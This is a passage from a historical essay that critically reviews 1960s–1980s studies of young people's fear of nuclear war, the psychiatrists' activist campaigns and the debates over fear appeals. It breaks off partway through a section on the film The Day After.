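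Escalona counted any mention of war and peace, so the 70% figure does not measure how many children feared the bomb. It also varied widely with class. War came up in 39% of answers from the poorest groups (excluding a small group from Harlem, who were the gloomiest), 62% from the lower middle class, 77% from the middle of the middle class, and 100% from the upper middle class. Escalona thought poor children were less concerned with remote dangers because they were worrying about gangs, grades and jobs. But the older private-school pupils also tended to write essays, with opinions on disarmament and the World Court, and longer answers have more chances to mention war. The poor children who did mention war were at least as pessimistic as the others.

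The group used four versions of the questionnaire, some before the Cuban missile crisis and some during and after it. Escalona warned that her results supported no general conclusion, even about New York City.

Schwebel surveyed about ten times as many young people as Escalona around the Berlin and Cuban crises, from third-graders to first-year college students. He asked them directly whether there was going to be a war, whether they cared and why, and what they thought of fallout shelters. Almost half expected a war in their lifetime and feared a nuclear disaster, according to Schell (1986), in *Nuclear Issues and Student Anxiety*, a thesis on peace education that reviews this research. But Schwebel had raised the subject of war himself, at a time when the newspapers were full of it. He also found that the better-informed students were both more afraid and more hopeful about peace. Researchers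 found the same combination twenty years later.

### Students who knew what the study was about

Systematic research then stopped for about fourteen years, until Beardslee and Mack gave questionnaires to 1,143 students in three American cities between 1978 and 1980. They surveyed whole classes but did not choose the schools systematically, and all their questions were about nuclear matters. When they asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, one student wrote of "the world's final demise". Another wrote of smokestacks and red warning lights, which sounds more like a power station than a bomb.

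More than half of these students said that nuclear advances had affected their plans for marriage, children or the future in general. Hargraves gave the same questionnaire to older students in Burnaby, British Columbia, in 1984, and 29% said their plans to marry and have children had been affected. The American figure also covers other plans, which may explain part of the gap. Both studies used convenience samples, which can differ this much for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons and can't be taken to represent a whole country.

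Goodman and colleagues interviewed 31 Boston teenagers, all of whom felt that nuclear weapons affected their lives every day. Some planned to move away from cities, and a few had decided not to have children. Most still thought that some nuclear weapons were necessary. Schell quotes the interviewers' observation that most of the teenagers "live on two levels", expecting to have no future but planning for one anyway. Each interview lasted a single session, so it is unclear which of these attitudes the teenagers held more of the time.

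### National samples

The survey researcher Jerald Bachman had much better data. Every spring from 1976 to 1982, his team surveyed between about 16,700 and 18,900 high-school seniors at some 130 schools chosen to represent the United States. The survey covered the students' lives and values in general, with nuclear war as one subject among many. The share of boys who said they often worried about the chance of nuclear war rose from 7.2% in 1976 to 31.2% in 1982, while the share who said they never worried fell from 19.9% to 4.6%. The girls' answers changed just as much.

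This increase came before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, its film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in November 1983, so the film can't have caused it. The collapse of détente in the same years fits the timing better. The seniors also weren't unusual for their time. Schell cites a review of opinion polls in which 28% of American adults in 1982 worried "often" or "a great deal" about nuclear war. The wording was different, but these results give little sign that young people were especially afraid.

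The share of Bachman's seniors who agreed that "nuclear or biological annihilation" would probably be mankind's fate within their lifetimes also rose, from 23.1% to 35.3% among boys and from 20.2% to 36.0% among girls. In 1982, 46% of black seniors agreed, compared with 34% of white seniors, and students who did not plan to go to college were consistently more pessimistic than those who did. Beardslee cited these differences in disputing Coles's view that deep concern was largely limited to the children of upper-class activists. They also suggest that Escalona's counts of who mentioned war understated how pessimistic poorer children were.

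Surveys of what young people expected are also hard to interpret. In 1984, 51% of the 514 teenagers in a national Gallup survey called a nuclear war in their lifetimes somewhat likely, and another 15% very likely. But in *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 high-school students in New Jersey, only a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States, and a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast. A student can call a war "somewhat likely" and still think it probably won't happen, so Gallup's total of 66% probably includes many who would not have said they expected one.

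### Finland and the Soviet Union

In February 1983 Solantaus and colleagues mailed a questionnaire about health habits to 6,851 Finns aged 12 to 18, and 5,572 answered. The young people had to write down their three main hopes and three main fears before they reached any questions about war. War was the most common fear at every age.

Beardslee reports that 81% of the children listed it. Schell gives 79% for the twelve-year-olds, who were the most fearful, and 48% for the eighteen-year-olds, which would make an overall figure of 81% impossible. Beardslee may have confused the figure with the response rate, which was also 81%. Either way, the fear was very common, and more common than the researchers had expected in a neutral country without nuclear weapons. Some children who wrote "war" may have been picturing soldiers crossing the border rather than nuclear weapons, since many had grandparents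 who had fought the Soviet Union in the Second World War.

Several other studies also found the most fear at about age twelve. One explanation Schell reports is that children this age have begun to imagine other people's suffering but have not yet learned to cope with the thought. Alternatively, eighteen-year-olds may have more worries competing for the three places on the list, including exams, jobs and military service, so an eighteen-year-old could fear war as much as he did at twelve and no longer list it. Other worries may also have kept Escalona's poor children from mentioning war.

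In 1983, Eric Chivian and other American researchers worked with Soviet physicians to survey 293 young people at two Pioneer camps in the Soviet Union. One camp was for the children of airport workers and the other for children who had excelled in schoolwork, sports or citizenship. Beardslee reports that almost 90% found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing or very disturbing, while Schell puts the figure at close to 99%. Yet, according to Beardslee, 75% of the Soviet children felt positive about the possibility of preventing a nuclear war, compared with 25% of American students.

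Virtually all of these children had taken part in official peace education, so they would have known what adults, particularly visiting Americans, expected to hear about war. In the autumn of 1986 the researchers tried again with ordinary classrooms in the Tambov and Rostov regions and 20 randomly selected schools in Maryland. Soviet teenagers still seemed more optimistic about the future in general, according to Education Week (1987), and Chivian suggested that the way each country's media portrayed life there might explain the difference. The choice of camps therefore did not fully explain the earlier result, but children in ordinary Soviet classrooms would also have been exposed to official optimism.

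### One group of students, 9% or 58%

Goldenring and Doctor's study of 913 California students is the best evidence of how much the results depend on the question. The researchers first asked the students to name their three greatest worries, and Schell reports that only 9% named war or nuclear war. They then showed the students the list of 20 worries on which nuclear war came third, and 58% said they were worried or very worried about it.

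Suppose Helen's fourteen-year-old son fills in this questionnaire. For his three worries he writes algebra, making the basketball team and his grandmother's operation. Then he sees "nuclear war" on a list, thinks of the missiles on the news, and marks it as very worrying. If an interviewer spent an hour asking him about the bomb, he might say that it is always at the back of his mind. All three answers could be honest, but only the first shows what he would worry about if nobody asked him about nuclear war.

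| Young people | What they had to do | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 913 Californians, 1983 | Name three greatest worries | 9% named war or nuclear war | Schell |
| 356 Chicago juniors, 1983–84 | Talk about problems facing the world | About 20% raised nuclear issues, including energy | Beardslee |
| Over 1,000 Toronto students, 1984 | Name three greatest worries | 51% named war and peace | Beardslee |
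| 5,572 Finns, 1983 | Name three main fears | 79% at age 12 and 48% at age 18 named war | Schell |
| 917 Swedes aged 13 to 15 | Choose greatest worry from a list of 14 | 42% chose nuclear war | Schell |
| 913 Californians, 1983 | Rate 20 worries | 58% were worried or very worried about nuclear war | Beardslee |
| 293 Soviet campers, 1983 | Rate 15 worries | About 90% or more found nuclear war disturbing or very disturbing | Beardslee, Schell |

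The wording explains the jump from 9% to 58% in California, because the same students gave both answers, but not why so few Californians named war unprompted when half of Toronto's students did. The Finnish and Canadian researchers asked for hopes as well as fears, which may have led students to think about the wider future, and they counted answers under the broad heading of war and peace. Students' fears may also have differed between countries. When the Swedish researchers adapted the Californian questionnaire, nuclear war ranked first among the Swedes' worries, compared with third among the Californians'.

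In Offer's Chicago interviews, a fifth of the students raised nuclear issues. This was closer to the low Californian figure, even though they were asked about the world's problems, a question that invites answers about public affairs. Those who raised nuclear issues did not differ from their classmates in sex, race, class, idealism, coping ability, drug abuse or delinquency, which gives little support to the idea that they were an unusually sensitive minority who saw a danger that everyone else had shut out.

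### What parents and children didn't tell each other

Researchers agreed more closely that most children seldom talked about nuclear war at home. In California, 51% of the students had never discussed it with their parents, and another 39% had done so only a few times. Students in Toronto discussed it at home less than unemployment or their own job plans, which suggests more than teenagers' usual reluctance to talk to their parents. About a third of the Finns had discussed war and peace at home in the previous month, and more had done so with friends. Most young people learned about the danger from television, newspapers and school. Only the Soviet children seemed to talk about it much with their families.

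Teenagers in the Swedish study badly underestimated how much adults worried about nuclear war. Only 17% thought that adults were very worried, and 46% thought adults were hardly concerned. Yet in a 1982 survey, 78% of Swedish adults had put nuclear war among their three greatest worries. The adults had apparently hidden their worry from their children.

Helen might keep quiet because she doesn't want to frighten her son. Her son sees her calm and concludes either that there is nothing to fear or that she doesn't care. If he is frightened, he now has a reason not to mention it. Beardslee thought that many young people were alone with their fears in this way, and that adults avoided the subject because they found it painful and felt helpless.

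Some evidence supports Helen's caution. In a 1964 study, Wrightsman found that parents who worried a lot about war tended to have children who did too, and that children were more anxious in homes where people often discussed it. These are only correlations, and frightened children may start the discussions themselves. In California, the most worried students had also talked more with their parents, but they were more hopeful than the others that a war could be prevented.

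To test what happens when an adult does raise the subject, Schell gave questionnaires to 199 seventh-graders before and after some of them took a course on peace and nuclear issues. Those who took it became marginally more anxious, but their sense of personal control rose significantly. A similar course for university students produced no significant change in anxiety or sense of control. The seventh-graders' results suggest that informing children need not leave them feeling helpless, although it may not calm them.

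### Escalona's theory of harm

Escalona worried more about the nuclear threat's effect on children in general than about the children who were frightened. She believed that it had a "corrosive and malignant influence" on normal development, and she described how this might happen. Children learn to be adults by copying the adults around them. If those adults respond to the threat with evasion, despair or hatred of the enemy, children will copy that, or conclude that growing up means becoming helpless. Adolescents also need a reason to give up the security of childhood, usually the promise of work, love and independence, and those who don't expect to have a future have less reason to grow up.

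She called this a hypothesis. Her questionnaires could not test it because they recorded what children expected, not how they developed. Like Lifton's claim about universal numbing, it also implied that everyone was affected, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

In September 1983 three children told a House committee about their fears, over the strong objections of its Republican members. In *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears*, Mirga (1983) quotes an eleven-year-old from Iowa who said, "I want a future, too." Goldenring and Doctor submitted their findings as testimony to the same committee.

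Three years later Beardslee, who was deeply concerned about the subject, conceded that no study had shown the threat to cause serious psychopathology in young people. He added that no large study had tried to find out. There were case reports of distress, and many young people said the threat affected them, but there was hardly any research on whether it changed their behavior.

### The worried students who were doing well

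Some studies, however, linked worry about nuclear war to better adjustment or a stronger belief that one could make a difference. The most worried Californians scored significantly better than their classmates on questions about self-esteem and adjustment. In Toronto, the students who felt fear almost every day thought more about their own futures and were more likely to believe they could influence politics. Those who reported no fear expressed the most helplessness and the least interest in planning ahead. In Finland, young people who thought they could help prevent a war were more anxious about it than those who saw no possibility of change.

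Schell suggests that anxious young people may cope by coming to believe in their own influence. Fuld and Nevin's explanation for adults would also work, since people who think they can affect the outcome have more reason to pay attention to the danger. These studies took all their measurements at one time, so they can't show that worrying about nuclear war helped anyone.

Other studies were less reassuring. *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war* (Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger, 1987) found that, among 270 adolescents in the Midwest, those who felt most threatened were also the most pessimistic about both themselves and the world. Newcomb had linked nuclear anxiety to low self-esteem and drug use. A second Toronto survey, of 1,020 students, found that those who feared nuclear war daily were also the most anxious about jobs and unemployment, so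 some of them may just have been anxious in general.

Diamond and Bachman's distinction between concern and despair helps to reconcile these results. In *Monitoring the Future*, the national survey of high-school seniors, students who often worried about nuclear war were hardly more likely than others to expect annihilation. The worriers tended to be politically engaged. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* linked despair to low self-esteem, political alienation, acting out and various signs of poor mental health. The Californians' worry looks like concern. Rudoy and colleagues' most threatened students seem closer to despair, since the beliefs at issue included that a nuclear war was probable and that nobody could survive one.

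It is still unclear whether despair about the bomb made students unhappy. A depressed seventeen-year-old is likely to be pessimistic about many things, and would probably agree with a statement about annihilation without having thought much about nuclear war. In *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, Diamond and Bachman found that as tension rose, young people tended to decide that nuclear war was not an imminent problem rather than become fatalistic about it.

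### Five years later in Finland

To separate cause from effect, researchers needed to follow the same young people over time. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) did so in Finland, in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*. Between 4 December 1990 and 16 January 1991, as the Persian Gulf War approached, students at ten high schools reported how often they had feared nuclear war in the previous four weeks. Their average age was nearly 17, and 47% agreed to a follow-up. In 1995, those who agreed answered the General Health Questionnaire, which screens for problems such as anxiety, depression and an inability to cope. The researchers excluded people who had used mental health services in 1991 or earlier, along with two whose answers were incomplete, leaving 626.

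| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | People | Scored as having a common mental disorder in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% |

The researchers then adjusted for anxious temperament and for what they called an immature defense style, which includes habits such as projection, denial and acting out. After this adjustment, students who had feared nuclear war at least weekly still had about twice the odds of a disorder as students who had not feared it. Odds are the ratio of people with a disorder to people without one, so doubling the odds raises the risk by less than double. Before adjustment, the risk was 42% in the weekly group and 24% in the group without the fear, or about 1.7 times as high. Students who were afraid less than once a week had no clearly raised risk after adjustment.

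This is the best evidence of harm, because the researchers measured the fear first and adjusted for many other possible causes, including self-esteem, depression and bad experiences. But they did not give the General Health Questionnaire at the start, so some of the students may already have had the problems it detected in 1995. The questionnaire's threshold was also low, since 31% of the whole group counted as having a disorder. Even if weekly fear caused the entire unadjusted difference, it would account for only about 25 of the 194 people above the threshold.

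The study also did not measure how often the students feared anything else. A student who is frightened of nuclear war every week may be just as frightened of cancer or a car crash, and any of these fears might have predicted trouble five years later. Grossmark's experiment with the poems had included a car crash for this reason. The trait anxiety scale was a stronger predictor than fear of nuclear war. It should have measured some of this general fearfulness, but a short questionnaire about temperament won't measure all of it.

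The study's timing is also a limitation, because it measured fear during a few unusually tense weeks and not the effect of growing up under the threat of nuclear war. *Increasing Fear of Nuclear War among Adolescents before the Outbreak of the Persian Gulf War* (Poikolainen et al., 1998) found that the fear grew between December and the last two days before the fighting began. A student who answered on 15 January might therefore have reported more fear than a month earlier. These differences in timing would probably make a link between fear and later problems harder to detect, rather than create a false one.

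The study's title claims that the fear increases the risk, but its conclusion allows that the fear may be only a sign of an existing vulnerability. A student who is frightened of nuclear war every week deserves a school counselor's attention in either case, but the difference matters a great deal for judging whether the nuclear threat damaged a generation. Poikolainen and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had followed young people in this way, so nobody had tested Escalona's theory even to this limited extent during the Cold War.

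## The dispute among psychiatrists and psychologists over activism

Several of the psychiatrists who studied children's fear of nuclear war were also campaigning against the arms race. Their critics thought the campaigning biased the research and frightened the children. The campaigners also argued among themselves about whether frightening adults would make them act.

### From the clinic to Congress

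In 1964 the Group for the Advancement of Psychiatry, an American association that issues reports on public questions, published *Psychiatric Aspects of the Prevention of Nuclear War*. Jerome Frank, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins University, published his book *Sanity and Survival* in 1967. He had also studied peace activists with a colleague, Earl Nash. The communication researchers Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti describe that study in *Scared stiff*, a 1986 article of advice to the peace movement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Frank and Nash found that the activists' most characteristic emotions were fear and anger, and speculated that activism put destructive feelings to constructive use.

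In 1977 the American Psychiatric Association set up a task force on the psychological effects of nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and Beardslee and Mack did their questionnaire study for it. By the time the task force published its report in 1982, doctors were prominent in the nuclear freeze movement. Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician, had revived the antinuclear group Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1978, and she told audiences across the United States what a nuclear explosion would do to their town. Other doctors estimated how little would be left to treat the injured. Herbert Abrams of Harvard Medical School concluded that a full-scale war would destroy 80% of the country's medical resources, according to a 1984 article in The Harvard Crimson. The psychiatrists added that the threat was already harming people, especially children.

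The House Select Committee on Children, Youth, and Families' *Children's fears of war* (1984) records a hearing on 20 September 1983 at which Mack and three children testified. Mirga reports that Mack cited a 61% rise since 1975 in the share of high-school seniors who expected nuclear or biological annihilation in their lifetimes. This was a relative increase, from a little over a fifth of seniors to a little over a third. One of the children, sixteen-year-old Ursell Austin from Oakland, said she thought about the bomb nearly every day and wondered whether she should have children. She had first heard of it by chance, from a television program about Hiroshima. Her schools had never discussed it, and she suspected her teachers were afraid to or didn't think it mattered.

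Mack's allies could say that silent adults had left her alone with her fear, while the critics could point out that television had frightened her in the first place. Thomas Bliley, a Republican from Virginia, wanted the committee to look at teaching guides and comic books with pictures that he said would keep children awake at night. A researcher from Tufts University ridiculed the attention given to nuclear war at the expense of children's other worries.

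An essay in The Appendix (2014) helps to explain why children were such effective witnesses. Victorian parents had expected children to overcome fear, but by the twentieth century experts were advising parents to spare them from it. Parents could tell a child that the bogeyman didn't exist, but they couldn't say that about nuclear weapons, which adults had built.

### The argument for breaking down defenses

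The campaigners seldom set out their reasoning in full, but it depends on these premises:

1. Nuclear war is a real and serious danger.
2. Most people know this, so their calm must be a defense against a fear they can't bear.
3. The defense stops them from doing anything to prevent a war.
4. Psychiatrists and psychologists know how to weaken defenses, and have a duty to help prevent harm on this scale.

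They concluded that clinicians should use their skills to make the public face its fear.

Few of their critics denied the first premise, but the second was much harder to establish. The Harvard Crimson's *Arms and the Mind* reports that Eric Chivian, who later surveyed Soviet children, told a Harvard meeting in November 1981 that 79% of the public tried not to worry about nuclear war. He compared the subject to the sun, which people can look at only briefly. Trying not to worry may be a defense against fear, but it is also a sensible response to a danger one can't do anything about.

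Mack and Beardslee saw the shortage of research on young people's feelings as another sign of denial. They suspected that adults had made "a kind of compact with ourselves not to know". But researchers neglect many subjects for other reasons, and Beardslee later acknowledged that this one was unusually difficult to study and had received little funding.

*Talking with your kids about war* (Ross, 1984) argues that adults push the fear out of their minds and that children are less able to. If that is true, children's fears show what adults would feel without their defenses, which would explain why surveys of children mattered so much to the campaign. But children also fear things that adults have good reason not to fear, so their greater fear doesn't show that adults are suppressing anything.

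The second premise could be as hard to test as Lifton's theory of numbing. Peace Magazine's *Dealing With Nuclear Anxieties In Children* complains that people resent anyone who brings "repressed truths into broad daylight". But an audience might also resent a speaker because it thinks he is wrong.

Caldicott's own life counts against the third premise. She told an interviewer that she didn't think about nuclear war most of the time, and that she sewed, baked cakes and looked after her family as if life would go on. This didn't stop her from leading a national campaign, and may have made leading it bearable. So at most, some defenses block action in some people.

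Even if all four premises were true, they wouldn't show that breaking down people's defenses would help the freeze. Hamilton's deterrentists trusted in a strong arsenal, so they might want more missiles if a psychiatrist made them feel the danger more intensely. The fourth premise also treats the public like patients, who have asked for treatment and can stop it. A voter who opposes the freeze hasn't asked anyone to treat her opinion as a symptom.

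### Coles and the children who didn't mention the bomb

Robert Coles, a Harvard psychiatrist, thought that deep concern about nuclear war was largely limited to the children of affluent activists. He spoke in the summer of 1984 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico town where scientists had built the first atomic bombs. He said that reporters and some social scientists quickly interviewed children the morning after a television drama about nuclear war and believed them when they said they were frightened. "You always have to ask, Which people are frightened?" he said.

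In his own research, Coles said, he had interviewed about 100 children of all ages and backgrounds 25 to 30 times each, another 200 about five times each, and some 35 teachers. Poor Pueblo children in New Mexico were more skeptical of the white world than interested in its weapons. Black children he knew in Roxbury, a poor part of Boston, talked about heroin, alcohol and a future without work. He did find real fear of the bomb among some better-off children.

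Beardslee replied that Coles's published account didn't say how many children he had interviewed, how he had chosen them or how he had described the interviews to them. Coles's 1984 figures resolve only the first complaint. His thousands of conversations can reveal a great deal about the 300 children he interviewed, but we can't generalize to other children without knowing how he found them. For example, if he met most of the affluent children through the antinuclear movement, he would naturally have found that they were worried and their parents were activists.

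Beardslee also cited the national surveys against Coles. In the Toronto study, the students who felt afraid of nuclear war almost every day came from poorer families than the other students, and their parents were no more likely to have been active on the issue. This is nearly the reverse of what Coles described.

Coles may still have been right about what poor children chose to talk about, as Escalona's results in New York suggest. A boy in Roxbury could expect a nuclear war and still worry more about drugs. Coles thought a researcher had to know how much a worry mattered compared with everything else in a child's life, and most questionnaires measured that poorly.

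Coles found activists' children the most concerned, while Sandman and Valenti cite a report that these children were far more confident about their futures than most. Both could be accurate, because Diamond and Bachman found that worrying about nuclear war and expecting annihilation were largely separate.

### "Terrorizing Children"

In "Terrorizing Children", published in the magazine Commentary in 1985, the psychologist Joseph Adelson and the education scholar Chester Finn argued that adults were creating the fear they claimed to measure. They thought amateurs at surveys had done most of the studies, using poor methods and with an obvious political purpose. The following year, Ryerson applied their argument to what schools were teaching in "The Scandal of Peace Education", also in Commentary. He warned that the lessons might be iatrogenic, meaning that the treatment causes the illness.

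The charge of amateurism fits some of the research, including Beardslee and Mack's questionnaires, but not Bachman's national surveys, which found rising fear too.

Mack was inconsistent. In an interview with The Harvard Crimson, he urged caution in "claiming importance for the findings thus far". But he also wrote the opening justification for *Choices*, a 1983 teaching guide for junior high schools from the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union. There he claimed that recent studies demonstrated a "significantly adverse impact on the emotional lives of young people". No study had demonstrated this, as Beardslee conceded in 1986.

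*Choices* was demanding material for thirteen-year-olds. In the first lesson they looked at a picture of a mushroom cloud, heard a child's memories of Hiroshima, and listed their feelings in small groups. Later they could draw circles on a map of their own city to show what a one-megaton bomb would do at each distance. The guide encouraged teachers to admit their own fears so that students would admit theirs more freely. Helen's son, who wrote "algebra" when asked on a questionnaire about his worries, might well have begun to worry about nuclear war after these lessons.

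But lessons like these can't explain the rise in students' fear that Bachman measured, because Ryerson dates their arrival in schools to the autumn of 1982, months after the last survey that recorded the rise. A 1984 column in Crisis Magazine blamed the freeze movement as a whole. It cited a Washington Post survey in which 64% of teenagers, but only 43% of adults, named the nuclear buildup as their top concern, and argued that graphic propaganda affected the young more. The movement may have contributed to the later part of the rise, but students' fear was growing before the freeze campaign began. From 1981, the movement's influence is hard to separate from that of the new missiles and the Reagan administration's talk of winning a nuclear war, which the column itself called irresponsible.

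Little direct evidence shows how the lessons affected students. Schell's study of seventh-graders was fairly reassuring, but it was small and her course wasn't *Choices*.

Proof that adults caused the fear also wouldn't be enough to establish Adelson and Finn's argument. A doctor who tells a patient she has cancer frightens her, and is usually right to do so. If the danger of nuclear war was as great as Mack believed, some fear was justified even if it came from a lesson. The better objection to the lessons is that, unlike the patient, who can choose a treatment, a thirteen-year-old can't vote and has no say over missiles. Scaring her is hard to defend unless the lesson also gives her something useful to do.

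*Choices* seems to recognize this problem, but it responds with a false story. Japanese scientists had watched a young monkey learn to wash sweet potatoes, and other monkeys copy her. In the guide's version, once a hundredth monkey had learned, the habit passed from mind to mind until almost the whole troop had it. No scientist had observed the habit spreading that way. "You may be the 'Hundredth Monkey,'" the guide told students. The story was meant to raise their sense of efficacy by suggesting that one more convinced child might be enough.

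Conservatives outside the universities took up the critique. *Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism*, from campaigner Phyllis Schlafly's website, quotes letters by ten- to twelve-year-olds whose teachers had made them read *Warday*, a novel about a nuclear attack. "I pray I am lucky and die," one child wrote. Neither the letter writers nor the three witnesses before the House committee were a representative sample of American children.

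### The researchers' own feelings

Fiske made a milder criticism in 1987. She warned activist psychologists that they might overestimate how many people shared their attitudes. She also described the danger of a prescriptive stance, or starting from the view that people ought to treat nuclear war differently from other political issues. A psychologist who starts there will see ordinary inattention as a symptom that needs a special explanation.

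In the same article, Fiske suggested strategies for those who wanted to increase activism, so she was not telling psychologists to stay out of politics. Her position was consistent, because a psychologist can campaign for a freeze and still report that most people rarely think about nuclear war. The risk is that campaigning will influence which explanation for this the psychologist finds convincing.

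Beardslee recognized part of the problem when he compared researchers' reactions to countertransference, the psychoanalytic term for the feelings a patient stirs up in the therapist. He thought that painful feelings about nuclear war helped explain why so few people had studied the subject, and that adults should work through their own feelings before talking to children. Fiske's warning suggests that the same feelings could also bias the existing studies.

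The two sides never ran the studies that might have settled the dispute. The Association for Psychological Science reports that research on the psychology of nuclear war was extremely active in the 1980s but had quieted down by the 1990s. Later writers sometimes overlook the dispute. For example, *How do we help children cope with fear of nuclear war?* (2017), a Los Angeles Times opinion article from the crisis over North Korea's weapons, presents the studies of the 1980s as having documented the effects of nuclear fear on the young.

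### Bombing runs and despair workshops

Activists called Caldicott's standard speech the "bombing run". In it, she described in brisk detail what would happen if a small nuclear warhead exploded where the audience was sitting. Thousands of activists said that hearing her had brought them into the movement, and every week hundreds of them tried to give the same speech.

By 1984 some of her colleagues wanted to stop the bombing runs. Jane Wales, the executive director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, said the time for them had passed. She had realized this when someone interrupted one to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" The next year Sanford Gottlieb, who worked with antinuclear groups on campuses, warned that courses dwelling on blast, fire and radiation left many students feeling more powerless and depressed than before.

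The Buddhist scholar and activist Joanna Macy offered a gentler method in *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1983). In workshops run by a network called Interhelp, people talked about the fear and despair they already felt about nuclear war. Macy believed that if people shared these feelings in a safe setting, they could put the energy they had used to suppress them into action. Frances Peavey, a contributor to the book, told organizers never to follow a terrifying film with more horrifying facts, because overwhelmed people go numb, forget or turn hostile.

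The workshops were probably kinder than the speeches, but they depended even more on the theory of numbing. If someone has never felt much despair about the bomb, a workshop can't release it, though it might teach them to feel some. Most participants were already at least loosely involved in the movement, so we can't tell from their accounts how the method would have worked on anyone else. Sandman and Valenti liked the idea but pointed out that it wasn't practical for activists to put the rest of society through half-day workshops.

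Their own article started from the same theory. They argued that most people were numb, rather than apathetic or terrified, and that frightening them would only make them more numb. A talk about the horrors of house fires may persuade someone to buy a smoke alarm, they wrote, but it is useless to a person whose house is already burning. They guessed that frightening speeches revived committed activists and startled the apathetic into paying attention, but tormented everyone else. They called this a wager because nobody had tested it.

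They wanted activists to appeal to anger, love, hope and action instead. Anger directs attention outward, at whoever is responsible, whereas guilt and depression tend to immobilize people. Love gives people someone to protect. An experiment from the early 1960s had found that threats to a person's family won more support for community fallout shelters than threats to the person himself. Hope includes a believable picture of a world without nuclear weapons and confidence that one's own contribution will count. They thought the freeze drew in millions of people in 1982 because it offered credible hope, and that by 1985 many of them could no longer find hope in it.

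Sandman and Valenti's most practical advice about action was to start newcomers on something easy, public and likely to succeed, and not to make them feel that they knew or cared too little to belong. They based this on the experience of people who circulated petitions, who had noticed that passersby were more likely to read a leaflet after signing than before. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, this happens because someone who has just taken a public position wants reasons for having taken it.

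### Do fear appeals work?

By 1986 the research on fear appeals already counted against the wager. In a 1953 experiment, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach had found that a frightening lecture on neglected teeth was less effective than a mild one, and for years textbooks taught that moderate fear persuades best. But two reviews in the early 1980s concluded that more frightening messages generally changed attitudes and behavior more. Sandman and Valenti reported this fairly, but replied that the experiments dealt with topics such as smoking and seat belts, which frightened audiences little to begin with, and that hardly any had managed to frighten people badly. In one review, the correlation between how frightening a message was and how frightened the audience became was only 0.36, so differences between messages accounted for about 13% of the variation in people's fear.

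Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have mostly confirmed that fear appeals work. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) covered 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who received the frightening message scored higher on attitudes, intentions or behavior than about 61% of the comparison group. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The effect was larger in audiences with more women, which is consistent with the difference between men and women in the Connecticut experiment on nuclear war.

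The evidence much more strongly supports what Sandman and Valenti wrote about hope. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they also assured people that they could do something effective. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, found the most defensive reactions when a message was very frightening and offered little such assurance. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, accepted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. In the six that qualified, a greater threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high.

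These results suggest that the "bombing run" speech needed an answer to the question from the man who interrupted it. Fear wasn't necessarily the problem. If most Americans were inattentive rather than numb, as the surveys suggest, then Caldicott was right to think that many people needed startling. Sandman and Valenti could still say that nobody has tested fear appeals on people who are numb, but then their wager has no evidence behind it and applies to fewer people than they supposed.

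The experiments are also a poor match for nuclear war. Most concern health, where a person can protect herself by doing something known to work, such as getting vaccinated. Nobody could honestly promise Helen that signing a petition would protect her son. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found larger effects for actions people take once than for those they have to repeat, and disarmament campaigns need people to stay involved for years.

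This made it tempting to promise too much. Frank, who had been studying activists for more than twenty years, wrote to Sandman in June 1985 that the main obstacle to action was "simply a feeling of helplessness". He admitted that he had perhaps overemphasized the small signs that the movement was beginning to influence politics in order to combat that feeling.

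## The Day After and its audience

On Sunday, 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a two-hour film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Estimates of its audience range from just over 80 million to about 100 million, a record for a television film. Antinuclear campaigners hoped the film would frighten people into joining them, and conservatives feared it would. Several research teams questioned people before and after the broadcast, so there is more evidence about how people reacted to this fear appeal than to Caldicott's speeches.

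### A film about ordinary people

Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, got the idea for the film after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power station, in 1979. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how the project developed. Stoddard wanted to show what a nuclear war would do to ordinary Americans, and he called the film apolitical. The Defense Department offered to help only if the script blamed the Soviet Union for the war, and the film-makers refused. Supporters of deterrence considered a reference to the new American missiles in Western Europe inflammatory, and the film-makers cut it.

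ABC also had a financial reason to avoid politics. It offered advertisers slots before the film's attack scene and kept their names secret to prevent a boycott, but still reportedly had to accept less than the $135,000 it wanted for thirty seconds.

The film was less neutral than Stoddard claimed. Its writer, Edward Hume, listed Caldicott's book *Nuclear Madness* and material from Physicians for Social Responsibility among his sources, but none that suggested a war would be easy to survive. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". He preferred television to the cinema because he wanted to reach people who were waiting for the old comedy series *The Flying Nun*.

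The first half of the film follows people in Lawrence and Kansas City through an ordinary week while television news reports a worsening crisis over Berlin. A farming family, the Dahlbergs, prepares for a wedding. American missiles rise from silos in the fields, and Soviet missiles arrive minutes later. According to a newspaper preview in the files of the Reagan Library (2022), a surgeon played by Jason Robards is on the 37-mile drive to Lawrence when the missiles hit. Later, when the government tells farmers to scrape off the radioactive topsoil and start planting, they scoff. Squatters kill Jim Dahlberg, his daughter dies of radiation sickness, and the film ends with the dying surgeon weeping in the ruins of his house.

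No character expresses a political opinion. The fictional president gives a broadcast address after the attack, and MERIP's *From the Editors* (1983) said that the speech could have come from Reagan's teleprompter.

### Warnings and campaigns

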